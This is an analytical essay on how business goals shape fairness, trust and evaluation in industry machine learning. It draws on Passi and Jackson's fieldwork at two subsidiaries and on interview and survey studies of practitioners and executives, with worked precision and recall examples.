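The data scientists had meanwhile configured their models for specificity, hoping that the customers they flagged would really be at risk. This served the aim that the chief wanted to postpone. Passi and Jackson present it as serving both of his aims, but raising the decision threshold to improve specificity usually means missing more of the customers who leave, as in the third column, and a model that flags nobody has a specificity of 100%. The chief gave the interview in November, five months after the results meeting, and Passi and Jackson don't say when the data scientists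 learned what he wanted.

Better training might have cleared up some of the confusion, such as the different meanings of accuracy. But the choice between recall and specificity depends on whether the company would rather pay for unnecessary calls or lose subscriptions, which statistics cannot settle. The project is good evidence that commercial goals influence which errors count as expensive. It also shows that this influence can be loose, because the data scientists optimised for a business goal that was not their technology chief's first priority.

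### Records worth keeping

In the loan project, people argued more about the data. One of the two data scientists from the cancellation project was also working on CarCorp's leads, and he noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He didn't see why they would need a loan meant for borrowers with bad credit, so he suspected errors and proposed fixing them. The director told him, "Don't fix anything, please!" The parent company's technology chief explained that someone with a good salary may have run up debts or gone bankrupt.

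If he had removed these people, the model would have learned nothing about them, and no metric computed on the remaining records would have shown the gap. The managers' knowledge of the business kept real applicants in the data. Reputation also affected trust. Data scientists trusted a dataset more when it came from a business analyst than from a data engineer, and business staff trusted results more when a senior colleague presented them.

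Nobody protected the applicants in the troublesome 476–525 range, which straddled the cut-off of 500. Passi and Barocas note that mistakes near the cut-off were especially serious in this project, which aimed to find people just above it. The data scientist tried several remedies, but each lowered his model's score. He then deleted every record in that range and reported an accuracy of 76%. He admitted this was imperfect but thought it a good way forward.

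This figure is again precision, meaning that 76% of the applicants the model placed above 500 belonged there after the hard cases were removed. In use, the model would have faced the hard cases again, because CarCorp had no score range for about 90% of its applicants and could not have screened the hard cases out. Suppose the model marks 5,000 new applicants as above 500, of whom 3,000 have scores outside the deleted range and 2,000 inside it. If it is right for 76% of the first group and 52% of the second, it classifies 2,280 + 1,040 = 3,320 people correctly, or 66.4%.

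Even for the easier applicants, 76% precision is hard to interpret. Passi and Jackson compare it with a 50/50 chance, but the proper comparison is the share of the remaining applicants who had scores above 500. The paper doesn't report this share. If it was 70%, a program that marked everybody as above 500 would have had 70% precision.

Precision also measures what matters to the dealer, which is how many of the applicants he pays for will have the score he wants. An applicant with a score of 520 cares instead about whether the model will identify him as one of them. Recall measures this, but the paper gives no figure for it. The dealers were CarCorp's paying customers, so a measure that suited them fits the commercial setting. But the same team also reported precision at DeltaTribe, where the work did not involve lending, so they may simply have been used to it.

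Decisions like this one could easily have gone unrecorded, because the company documented its code carefully but recorded much less about how data scientists prepared data and chose models. While they were there, the researchers tried to change that by starting a scheme to document projects and decisions.

### Asking for trust without an explanation

CarCorp's data scientist had used a neural network, a model that passes data through many layers of simple calculations and whose individual results are hard for even its maker to explain. He presented it to the business team in slides, and the formulas soon overwhelmed them. The project manager said afterwards that he felt he was being asked "do you like these numbers?" rather than evaluating a model. The team didn't like the numbers. The data scientist thought that understanding how the model reached its decisions was "not that important",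 and compared the model to a child who learns to say "hi" without anyone knowing how.

Data scientists were willing to explain how an algorithm works in general, but most business staff wanted to know why the model had made a particular decision. The director said he could not tell them why one customer had scored 0.9 and another 0.84. He asked instead for "implicit trust with explicit verification", meaning that staff would accept the model's outputs provisionally and a pilot test would show whether they worked. If they did not, he would call the project a failure. But the business team did not trust the model enough even for a pilot.

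DeltaTribe's analysts, by contrast, agreed to pilot a model with a precision of about 30% after seeing a list of features they recognised. Two projects at two subsidiaries can't prove that an explanation matters more than a score, especially since CarCorp's team disliked the numbers as well as the lack of reasons. The team's refusal does show that managers at this company did not accept a model merely because someone told them it would help the business.

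Passi and Jackson conclude that trust in a company is a "collaborative accomplishment". Data scientists check one another's models technically, other staff question the assumptions, and the group decides whether the result is good enough to act on. This account convincingly explains how managers come to trust a model, but it offers little evidence about whether the model is trustworthy. The director described failure as a model that did not meet "the business requirements" and a team that did not add value. In both projects, staff trusted or distrusted a model as a tool for the business, which supports the claim that commercial goals shape what trust means inside a firm.

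The people being scored had no part in any of these judgements. The stakes were low for DeltaTribe's customers, who might get an unnecessary phone call, but a CarCorp applicant could miss out on a loan. That applicant had no say in whether precision was the right measure, whether to remove people with similar scores from the data, or whether the model needed explaining.

An explanation of the model's decisions might have led the staff to consider her interests. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues showed such explanations, in the form of charts, to 818 people without expertise in machine learning. The models approved or refused loans, and participants said how far they would trust them to decide on a loan for themselves and for others. The better a chart helped people understand a biased model, the less they trusted the model, largely because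 they noticed its bias. CarCorp's staff might have noticed bias too, although they would have seen it as sellers. But the researchers could also increase trust slightly by changing only the chart, so that people perceived less bias in an equally biased model. A firm that chooses explanations by how readily managers accept them may therefore end up with less revealing ones.

### Testing a model in use

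There are good reasons to support the director's position. A pilot measures what happens when staff act on a model, which is better evidence than a familiar list of features or a lecture on neural networks. Businesses also don't usually demand a full explanation before they act. CarCorp's own rule about a score of 500, for example, was partly word of mouth. And by Jacovi and colleagues' account, trust that results from a well-designed pilot would be warranted, because it would come from the model's demonstrated ability to do what the company had been promised.

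But this defence depends on a pilot taking place, and CarCorp's never began. DeltaTribe's analysts agreed to one, but Passi and Jackson report no outcome. The paper therefore shows one team trusting a model before a test and another withholding trust, but no case in which testing led a team to trust a model. Passi and Jackson also note that companies differ in how much data scientists stand to lose when a project fails. Where a failed pilot could end a career, a promise to admit failure is less credible.

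A pilot can also be misleading. Suppose DeltaTribe's staff had phoned the 100 customers at the top of the list and 70 had stayed. This would look like a success, but perhaps 75 would have stayed without the calls. To find out, the company would need a control group, a random selection of similar customers whom it leaves alone. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes one such comparison. Hoping to reduce cancellations, a South American mobile phone company phoned 54,089 customers to recommend a plan that would have saved them money on their past usage, and offered extra credit if they switched. It left another 10,058 alone. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers it had phoned cancelled, compared with 6.4% of those it had left alone.

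DeltaTribe's technology chief was prepared to contact 2,200 customers who had no plans to leave in order to reach the 500 who did, and he regarded the extra calls as merely inefficient. If those calls raised cancellations by 3.6 percentage points, as the phone company's did, they would drive away about 79 customers. Nobody knows whether that would have happened, because the phone company was calling heavy users to recommend a different plan. A pilot can measure how many customers are lost to false alarms, which the table above cannot show.

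A related weakness of the ranked list is that it orders customers by risk, while a company wants to know whom a call would persuade. Suppose one customer has a 90% chance of leaving without a call and an 88% chance with one, while a call lowers another customer's chance from 40% to 20%. The list ranks the first customer higher, but calling the second lowers the chance of leaving by ten times as much. *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* (Grewal, 2019) summarises later research in which Ascarza simulated both approaches using field data from a wireless provider and a membership organisation. Choosing customers by their likely response reduced cancellations more than choosing them by risk. A model with excellent precision and recall can therefore still direct calls to the wrong people.

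Even a well-designed pilot tests only the outcome the company has chosen. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that the phone calls drew people's attention to how much they had been overspending and prompted some to look at competitors' offers. That was a failure for the phone company, but some of the customers who left may have been better off.

The loan pilot would have had a worse blind spot. The director wanted to see whether lenders' opinion of the leads improved. But if CarCorp had used the model to decide whom to forward, lenders would never have seen the applicants it wrongly held back, so those mistakes could not have affected their opinion. CarCorp could have looked for such mistakes by also forwarding a random sample of low-scoring applicants and counting how many got loans. Dealers would have had to accept some poor leads during the test, and nobody in the published account proposed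 such a test.

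## Interviews with practitioners about fairness work

Fieldwork at one company cannot show whether other companies also fail to check whom their models wrongly reject. Most of the evidence about other companies comes from interviews. Of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops, with some combining these methods. Only two ran controlled experiments. The literature is also young, with two papers from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

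### More awareness, but low priority

*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2019) set the pattern for much of the research that followed. At the time, academic work on fairness consisted largely of statistical definitions and algorithms for satisfying them, and nobody had systematically asked the people building products what they needed. Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were.

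In studies from those early years, many participants had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had tested one usually did so after a public incident or because one employee cared about fairness, and some found biases by chance. According to Deng and colleagues, some participants in a 2021 study by Rakova and colleagues saw no responsible AI problems in their own work.

Studies since 2023 describe more organised fairness work. More companies have in-house procedures for fairness testing and employ people specifically for responsible AI. More practitioners use fairness toolkits, software packages that compute fairness metrics and offer ways to reduce disparities. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are two of the best known. At some companies, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

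Most comparisons between earlier and later studies involve different groups of people, so a change in who took part can look like a change in the industry. Recent studies often recruit responsible AI specialists, who work at companies that have such roles. The best evidence of a real change comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of the work.

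More than 120 of the papers report that companies rank fairness work below other AI development. A company can hire a fairness specialist and still give them little time and no engineers. Deng and colleagues describe responsible AI teams as understaffed and often burnt out, and some practitioners say their colleagues avoid the work because other projects have more resources.

The figure of 120 counts papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't measure what share of companies have it. All nine reviewers had published papers that qualified for the review, and they began their search with 45 papers they already knew. Most of them work at Microsoft, which makes one of the toolkits whose growing use they report. The review's figures on participants' countries also contradict one another, and the reported spread of sample sizes is mathematically impossible given the reported range.

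The review also has a large gap on generative AI. Its search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies concern models that predict or classify. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may be different. Interview findings about credit models and recommendation feeds may not apply there.

### Who talks, and about what

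For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people in 2022 who build recommender systems, the software that decides which products, posts or videos to show each user. The participants worked at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The interviewers first asked them to describe a recent project and mentioned fairness only later, which let the researchers see how central fairness was without prompting. This was a good precaution, because people who know a study is about fairness are likely to bring it up.

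The interviewers also told participants not to share confidential information, such as revenue or upcoming products. Some participants still worried about revealing something by accident, so the interviewers offered to take notes instead of recording. These conditions probably made the interviews possible, but they also ruled out the figures that would show how a commercial goal affected a decision. An engineer could say that other work took priority over a fairness change, but not that the change would have cost 2% of advertising revenue.

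Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*. All of them could see or control how their employer set priorities for responsible AI. Four were managers or executives, two worked on products and ten were scientists or engineers. The researchers found them through personal networks, social media and referrals, and sent them all the draft paper to check that they were comfortable with their level of anonymity. Two of the three authors worked for a responsible AI company, which has an interest in learning how to persuade other companies to spend more in this area.

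Recruitment like this favours people who care about the subject. Employees who think fairness work is a waste of time have little reason to give an hour to an interview for a small gift card, and employees whose company forbids interviews cannot take part. Fairness specialists will also tend to think their work is underfunded, as security or accessibility specialists might think of theirs. Executives who turned down their budget requests might give a different account, but researchers have interviewed few of them.

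A participant's job affects what their testimony can show. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI*. Six described a conflict between fairness and profitability, and six said they lacked the time or resources to test for bias. The sample included no machine learning engineers. Of the six who described the conflict, one worked in data analytics and the others in business development, customer support, IT and security, or trust and safety. Their answers are evidence that people throughout these companies expect fairness and profit to conflict, but much weaker evidence of what happened when somebody was building a model.

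Finally, interviews record people's explanations of their behaviour, which may differ from the actual reasons. If an engineer says that a deadline prevented a fairness test, that may be true, or the engineer may not have known how to run the test or may have found it dull. Seven of the 16 people whom Wang and colleagues interviewed said that others see responsible AI as grunt work. Lack of time is also more comfortable to admit to a researcher than lack of interest. Interviewers seldom see the project schedules that would help them tell which explanation is right.

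### How fairness becomes a check on outputs

Practitioners in different companies describe a similar sequence of events. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts on fairness in machine learning from universities and companies. They identified three constraints on evaluating fairness in industry: evaluators must balance competing interests, they lack power or access, and they need other people's support. Smith and colleagues argue that these constraints lead to "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for settling on an outcome that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. They call the whole process, from constraint to compromise, "pragmatic fairness".

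Settling for good enough can be reasonable. In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, a dissertation that includes the same interviews, Smith (2025) argues that fairness is too contested for anyone to achieve fully. On this view, the sensible aim is steady improvement. But it still matters who decides what is good enough, and in the interviews those people are often working to a launch date.

Fairness specialists usually reach a project late, when the product team thinks it has finished and sees any further work as delay. An employee of a large finance company gave Wang and colleagues a practical reason for this. Thousands of teams there were working on thousands of models, and about 80% of the models never got past the experimental stage. If specialists can review 200 models out of every 1,000, and only 200 will launch, they can cover all the launched models by waiting until they know which ones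 those are. If they started earlier, four out of five reviews would go to models that nobody will use. Waiting is sensible, but it means that specialists arrive after the team has chosen its target variable.

Practitioners who join a project late can change less of it. An employee of a social media company said that it is much easier to adjust a model's results afterwards than to change how the model learns, because many teams must coordinate to change the training. In the hiring example used earlier, an engineer could lower the decision threshold for group B until the model selected its applicants at the same rate as group A's, which would raise the ratio of selection rates from 0.6 to 1, though the law may not allow separate thresholds. But if past managers gave salespeople from group B the poorest territories, the sales figures would understate their ability, and the adjusted model would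 pass the test while still ranking group B's applicants by a misleading number. To fix that, the company would need a different target and possibly new data, which a team cannot get in the last two weeks before a launch.

Some companies negotiate the delay. The same social media employee described "time-boxes", in which a product team agrees to postpone its launch by a fixed number of weeks and to show that it used the time to work on responsible AI. Teams accept this because they know when the delay will end. But the team has promised only effort, so the launch can go ahead even if the work achieved little. Wang and colleagues point out that effort is little comfort to users who suffer the consequences.

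Staffing has a similar effect. Deng and colleagues report that companies assign engineers and data scientists to the main product first, and that responsible AI teams particularly lack designers, policy staff and people who work directly with users. These employees are best placed to find out what happened to a rejected applicant. Without them, a team will tend to check what it can compute from the model's predictions. *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), a literature review, describes a similar mismatch. It divides an organisation into four zones where someone could intervene, and finds barriers to responsible AI in all four but technical approaches in only some.

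### When the metric is accuracy

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners with backgrounds in 23 countries. The participants tended to confuse fairness with accuracy at first, but later discussed data quality, sensitive attributes and accountability. Their projects handled fairness inconsistently, and performance, deadlines and missing features often took priority.

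Treating accuracy as fairness is a mistake, though an understandable one, since a model that is always right would seem to wrong nobody. Real models make errors, and the same number of errors can have very different results for two groups. Suppose a lender scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group would repay a loan.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 35 |
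| Approved, would default | 15 | 5 |
| Refused, would repay | 5 | 15 |
| Refused, would default | 35 | 45 |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that are correct) | 80% | 80% |
| Recall (share of good borrowers approved) | 90% | 70% |

The model makes 20 mistakes about each group. For men, 15 of these are loans to people who will default, while for women, 15 are refusals of people who would have repaid. A team that reports accuracy for each group will see no difference between them, and a team that reports only the combined accuracy of 80% will not have compared the groups.

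Vague instructions make this mistake more likely. Boufaied and colleagues quote a sample requirement from earlier research that a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. Lenders cannot follow this literally, because they have to consider whether applicants have enough money to repay. An engineer given such a requirement has to decide what it means, and will probably choose a meaning that existing tests cover.

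Toolkits do not solve this problem because someone still has to know which metric fits the case. Deng and colleagues describe interviews by Balayn and colleagues (2023) in which many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then chose some to justify the model. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. This often fails because other columns, such as occupation or gaps in employment, can carry much of the same information. If a team deletes the column from its test data too, it can no longer measure how the model treats women.

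These errors come mostly from a lack of training, and a profit motive isn't needed to explain them. Even a generous budget wouldn't settle every question about what fairness means. The engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed struggled to define it for recommender systems, where a gain for sellers can be a loss for buyers. A platform that shows more work by neglected creators may show some users things they don't want. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which users often preferred gender-biased recommendations even when they knew about the bias. A public library recommending books would face the same conflict.

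Commercial goals still influence how a team handles an unclear definition of fairness. If the launch date is immovable, the team will tend to use whatever metric it already has, because the deadline leaves no time to clear up confusion that already existed. With six spare months, it might ask users or consult a lawyer.

### Start-ups and large companies

Small companies have less money for fairness work. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners at start-ups often recognise the value of testing for bias or explaining their models, but can do little of either while their companies struggle to survive. Large companies can employ separate teams and train existing staff. A bank employee told Wang and colleagues that his industry's slower pace also helped, because it wasn't constantly trying to be at the cutting edge.

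Large companies have trouble coordinating the work. Many teams may need to agree to a change in how a model learns, and a small group of specialists may have to cover thousands of models. A start-up with a few dozen employees can settle the same matter in a meeting if its leaders agree. One participant from a hiring start-up said its leaders were united behind its mission, and that the company had more freedom when it was not trying to raise money from investors. Two participants from small companies said outside grants had funded work on fairness for longer than revenue would have allowed.

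This suggests that a company's source of funds matters at least as much as its size. A start-up that needs new investment next quarter is under more pressure than one of the same size with a three-year grant. But the evidence is limited, because only four of the 16 participants worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, and people who volunteer to discuss responsible AI are unlikely to work at start-ups that ignore it.

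### Making the business case

Practitioners who want more time or staff for fairness work usually have to persuade someone responsible for revenue, so many of them make the business case for it. Wang and colleagues collected the arguments that had worked and some of the ways those arguments had gone wrong.

| Argument | What practitioners tell managers | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Other companies' failures ended up in the news | A company hides its fairness work in case journalists criticise it |
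| Customers | Clients will leave, or never come, if they distrust the product | People affected by the product may not be its customers |
| Legal risk | Fines and lawsuits will cost more than prevention | A test that finds a disparity creates evidence for a lawsuit |
| Competition | Responsible AI will set the company apart from its rivals | Nobody agrees on how much is enough, so a cheap gesture may do |

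All 16 participants said that fear of bad press motivated their company. Six said it was useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this the most effective method. Good press was a much weaker motive, except at one company that won a public award for ethics and then felt obliged to live up to it.

The customer argument is stronger in some businesses than in others. The hiring start-up sold to small companies that could not risk using a biased system, and its employee thought it could not make a profit without trust among underserved communities. In this case, the company's commercial interest matched the interest of the people being scored. At CarCorp, where the dealers paid, the same argument would have done little to help an applicant whom the model wrongly held back.

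Competition encourages fairness work partly because companies can afford to compete on responsibility. An employee of an electronics company observed that a business can do this even without the money to rival the largest firms in generative AI. Seven participants mentioned bad publicity about companies that had mistreated or dismissed their responsible AI teams, which gave other companies a chance to look better.

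### Legal risk as a reason to act, or not to look

Regulation gives practitioners an argument that managers already understand. Deng and colleagues report that staff cite both existing rules, such as European privacy law, and expected ones to present responsible AI as a condition of doing business. Even a rule that nobody yet enforces can lead a company to write policies and hire people. One finance employee told Wang and colleagues that his company already followed much stricter rules than the law required, because it thought the law might change. Another participant said companies act voluntarily, hoping to avoid tougher legislation.

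Expected rules can also discourage action. A different finance employee pointed out that a company cannot know what the next law will require, so a system it builds now might conflict with that law. Penalties also have to be large enough for managers to notice. Of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed, five worried that fines were too low or ineffective, though seven thought fines and orders to stop were at least somewhat helpful.

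An employee of a large entertainment company said that even a weak lawsuit could be dangerous if it reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, because embarrassing things might come out. Fear of this could lead a company to find and fix its problems before anyone sues, or to avoid measuring them so that there are no embarrassing documents to hand over. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies avoided assessing fairness because they feared that finding a problem would add to their liability.

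This is the best evidence in the interviews that business interests keep some concerns off the agenda. Most other explanations for a missing test, such as a shortage of time, data or training, are compatible with wanting to know the result, but avoiding a test because of what it might find is not. Still, the incentive to avoid the test comes from the law as well as from the company's wish to protect its money. If the law required the test, or protected companies that ran one and acted on it, the same wish could lead companies to test.

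Legal restrictions on collecting demographic data can hinder fairness work even at companies that want to do it. One participant's company got around such a restriction by collecting people's pronouns instead of their gender. Pronouns are a proxy for gender, and the workaround depends on a lawyer agreeing that the two are different.

### What the business case leaves out

Critics of the business case object that it makes room only for concerns that are profitable. For example, a team at a manufacturing company wanted to collect as much data as possible. An employee told them that a more explainable and transparent system would get people to talk more, "and that means more data for us." The team may have built a more transparent product as a result, but the argument depended on accepting their wish to collect as much data as possible, which a responsible AI specialist might have questioned.

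The same employee said that fairness and privacy now got "great traction", while accountability, transparency and effects on workers were harder to promote. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to public awareness. The same difference would appear if managers responded mainly to whatever could embarrass them, because a biased model makes a good news story, while a gradual loss of jobs among a client's staff may never be traced to the software.

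Deng and colleagues cite Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024), who describe organisations adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for appearances, without addressing the underlying harm. Ethical rules can also increase customers' trust in a product without making it more trustworthy. *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap* (2024) criticises calls for clear ethical rules when the purpose is to speed up adoption or create trust.

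Legal scholars use the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that satisfy a rule without changing much else. It begins when a law forbids something, such as discrimination, but leaves it unclear what firms must do. Firms respond by appointing officers, writing policies and setting up reviews. Courts then accept these procedures as evidence that a firm took care, even if its decisions are the same as before, so the firm has little legal reason to change them. Deng and colleagues take this account from Edelman's research on personnel departments after anti-discrimination law was passed, and from Waldman's later work on privacy.

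Interviews with practitioners suggest that responsible AI may be becoming a formality. In studies of finance, healthcare and personnel work, companies made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or staff who knew how to do it. Practitioners worry that their work is turning into a box-ticking exercise. The interviews can't show what the procedures changed, which would require comparing models from before and after a company introduced its reviews.

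Defenders of the business case reply that it wins resources nothing else will. A finance employee told Wang and colleagues that no company would care much about fairness "until it starts hurting their wallets." Another participant said a company needs revenue to pay the people who would work on the problem. A third said even an empty gesture can be useful because it makes room for further gestures. If a chief executive has publicly promised fair products, an employee who asks for a fairness test can quote the promise.

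The reply is partly right but overstated. Wang and colleagues also heard about successes that had little to do with money. One chief executive became interested after attending an academic conference on fairness. One participant found that appealing to colleagues' morals often worked. Another began to make progress after the company rewrote its values to include attention to users. These are isolated stories, as are many of the commercial successes.

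If responsible AI reliably made money, companies would have good reason to keep it when money was short, so a downturn is a better test of the business case for fairness work. Five of the 16 participants said they had more resources for it when the market was good, and three described hiring freezes and economic pressure that made the work harder to sustain. Managers seem to have accepted the business case when they had money to spare but doubted it otherwise, which suggests that companies saw the work more as a tolerable cost than as an investment.

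Wang and colleagues worry that their own advice is too accommodating to the world as it is, and that strategies which work within a company's existing incentives may be "more of a patch than a treatment". They also propose changing the incentives, including through corporate forms that let shareholders judge a company by more than its immediate profits. Their practical suggestions are still useful to an employee who needs two more engineers by next month. But that employee should probably also make the moral argument openly, because a concern justified only by profit is hard to defend once it stops being profitable.

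### Principles and practice

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, argue that it is misleading to describe a gap between principles and practices. The description assumes that the two are separate, that work runs in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes in the meantime. The interviews are often read this way, as showing that good principles fail in practice. In this reading, a company publishes a commitment to fairness, its product teams carry on as before, and researchers offer toolkits and checklists to bridge the gap.

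Ruster and Davis did fieldwork with three start-ups that had AI in their portfolios. They found that staff were developing their principles and practices together, moving back and forth between them, and changing their values as circumstances changed. At such a company, a checklist based on last year's principles could be out of date before anyone used it, and it would be wrong to blame a team for failing to follow a principle it was still writing.

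This criticism of the usual account is fair, but it rests on a narrow sample. Ruster and Davis chose organisations that were actively working on both their principles and their practices, which many companies are not. In a small start-up, the people who write the principles may also write the code, but "gap" seems a reasonable word when a policy office in a company with thousands of teams publishes a principle that most engineers never read.

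Giving up the idea of a gap between principles and practices also carries a risk. If a start-up revises its principles whenever they become inconvenient, they will always match its practices. An outsider could not tell from that match whether the company had learned something about fairness or had simply given way to its investors. Employees and critics can at least hold a company to a fixed principle, even one it neglects.

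Where a gap exists, profit may not be the cause. In *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 experts in 2023 about transparency and explainability at the BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, and found a gap there too, although the BBC does not exist to make money for shareholders. Large organisations of any kind have budgets, deadlines and departments that seldom talk to one another. A researcher who finds neglected principles at a company therefore still has to show that commercial goals, and not just the ordinary difficulties of a large organisation, caused the neglect.

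## Surveys and experiments on priorities

Researchers can use surveys to ask hundreds of people about concerns raised in interviews. In an experiment, they randomly vary one condition, such as an imaginary company's goal, so a reliable difference in people's answers must come from that condition.

### Practitioners compared with the public

If products neglect fairness, it may be because the people who build them care less about it than everyone else does. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) used a survey to compare three groups of Americans: 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers, who do small online jobs such as labelling training data, and 175 AI practitioners. Dropping people who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

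Participants first picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. They then rated individual values in particular settings, such as a bank that automatically rejects loan applications. Finally, they said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

In the first task, 76% of the public picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. But when they rated values one at a time, practitioners rated five of the seven values lower than the public did, including fairness. The gap for fairness was small, at 0.057 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, or less than a quarter of one step on the five-point scale people had used.

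The two results are compatible because picking five values measures only their relative importance. Suppose a member of the public gives six values, including fairness, the top rating of 5. She can pick only five, so she may leave out fairness. A practitioner who gives fairness a 4 and everything else a 3 will pick it, although he rates it lower than she does.

About 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this gap explains about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. When asked to choose between fairness and performance, the public split almost evenly and practitioners leaned towards fairness, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for politics and other characteristics. The setting mattered more, with people favouring performance in medicine and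 film recommendations, and fairness in lending and advertising. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict a preference for performance, which is weak evidence against the idea that technical training teaches people to put accuracy first.

These results weaken the claim that fairness is neglected because engineers don't care about it, but only somewhat. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a survey about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do. The choices also left out the main commercial pressures. "Performance" meant useful, accurate and prompt results, and nobody had to weigh fairness against revenue or a launch date. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a qualitative study that builds on this survey, adds that the answers did not show how people reasoned about their priorities.

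### What people in companies report

In *Technical challenges and perception*, Oldfield (2023) asked practitioners about their teams' actual work, repeating Holstein and colleagues' 2019 survey to see whether anything had improved. She advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people, and 21 responded. Of these, 45% said they prioritised fairness, 40% said they prioritised it moderately or a little, and 10% said they did not prioritise it at all.

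The sample is too small for the figures to mean much. If nine out of 20 people said they prioritised fairness, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about a quarter and two-thirds, even if the sample were random. Half of Oldfield's respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, while the earlier survey reached many more people at very large firms. She ran no statistical tests, and her comparison cannot show whether the industry changed.

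Oldfield's respondents could give several reasons for prioritising fairness. About 68% wanted to avoid breaking the law and 58% to avoid a public relations disaster, but 60% cited ethical responsibility and 95% wanted to improve their products. Oldfield concludes that the main reasons were avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. Her figures don't support this, since improving the product was the most common reason and ethics was about as common as publicity. They also don't show which reason would matter most if a fairer product cost more.

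*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study by Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, surveyed executives at 1,000 companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. In early 2024, 51% of the executives named privacy and data governance as an AI risk relevant to their company, 47% named cybersecurity, 45% reliability and 29% fairness. Nearly half (49.3%) saw responsible AI as a tool for revenue growth, while 13.4% said it slowed innovation.

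The business case seems to have reached many executives, at least as an idea. But only 26% named damage to their brand as a risk, although everyone Wang and colleagues interviewed had cited fear of bad press. Executives may think a scandal is unlikely, while their staff remember that raising the possibility helps in budget meetings.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), provides more recent figures. The institute and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders outside China in 2024 and again in 2025.

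| Risk | Considered relevant, 2024 | Considered relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2024 | Actively mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 29% | 22% |
| Explainability | 40% | 36% | 26% | 23% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 46% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 53% | 61% |
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 55% | 71% |

If every company that was mitigating a risk also considered it relevant, the share of companies acting on fairness, among those that considered it relevant, fell from 85% (29 ÷ 34) in 2024 to 73% (22 ÷ 30) in 2025. For inaccuracy, the share rose from 92% to 96%. These changes fit the claim that companies attend first to faults their customers notice, because inaccurate answers annoy the people paying for the product. They also fit a less commercial explanation, that inaccuracy became a bigger problem as companies adopted chatbots that invent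 facts.

The same survey gives some support to the view that companies lack knowledge more than willingness. In 2025, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, 48% named limited resources, and only 14% named a lack of executive support. But the respondents were business leaders, who may be less likely than other employees to report a lack of executive support.

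### Why the rankings disagree

Fairness rates high in one survey and low in another mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Jakesch and colleagues asked what is important for AI systems in general, while the surveys of executives covered risks to a particular company. An executive at a film-streaming service could say without contradiction that fairness matters a great deal and that her recommendation system is unlikely to discriminate against anyone. The two surveys of executives used similar questions and got similar answers. In 2024, 29% of the executives in one and 34% of the business leaders in the other considered fairness a relevant risk.

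The options offered also affect the answers. Executives could choose cybersecurity, which was not among the 12 values shown to practitioners. Practitioners could choose inclusiveness as well as fairness, while Reuel and colleagues treated diversity, non-discrimination and fairness as one item. Respondents' jobs probably affect their answers too, since executives are likely to have to deal with a data breach, while engineers are more likely to see that a model works badly for some group.

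People may also mean different things by fairness. Jakesch and colleagues told participants that a fair system treats everyone equally and works equally well for everyone. A lender could claim to meet that description because its model is equally accurate for men and women, even if the model refuses one group more often. Two people who both put fairness first might therefore disagree about whether to launch that model.

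### Stated priorities and actual conduct

People can call fairness a priority in a survey without committing to delay a launch for it, and most know which answer sounds better. Some practitioners told Oldfield that they would not take her survey because their employer might disapprove, but then answered similar questions in her more general survey about perceptions of AI. Of the respondents to that survey who worked on AI products, 84% said they considered fairness during development, but only 36% said they had a process for auditing their model or product. The group had about 19 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but such a large gap suggests that saying one considers fairness is not good evidence of having an auditing process.

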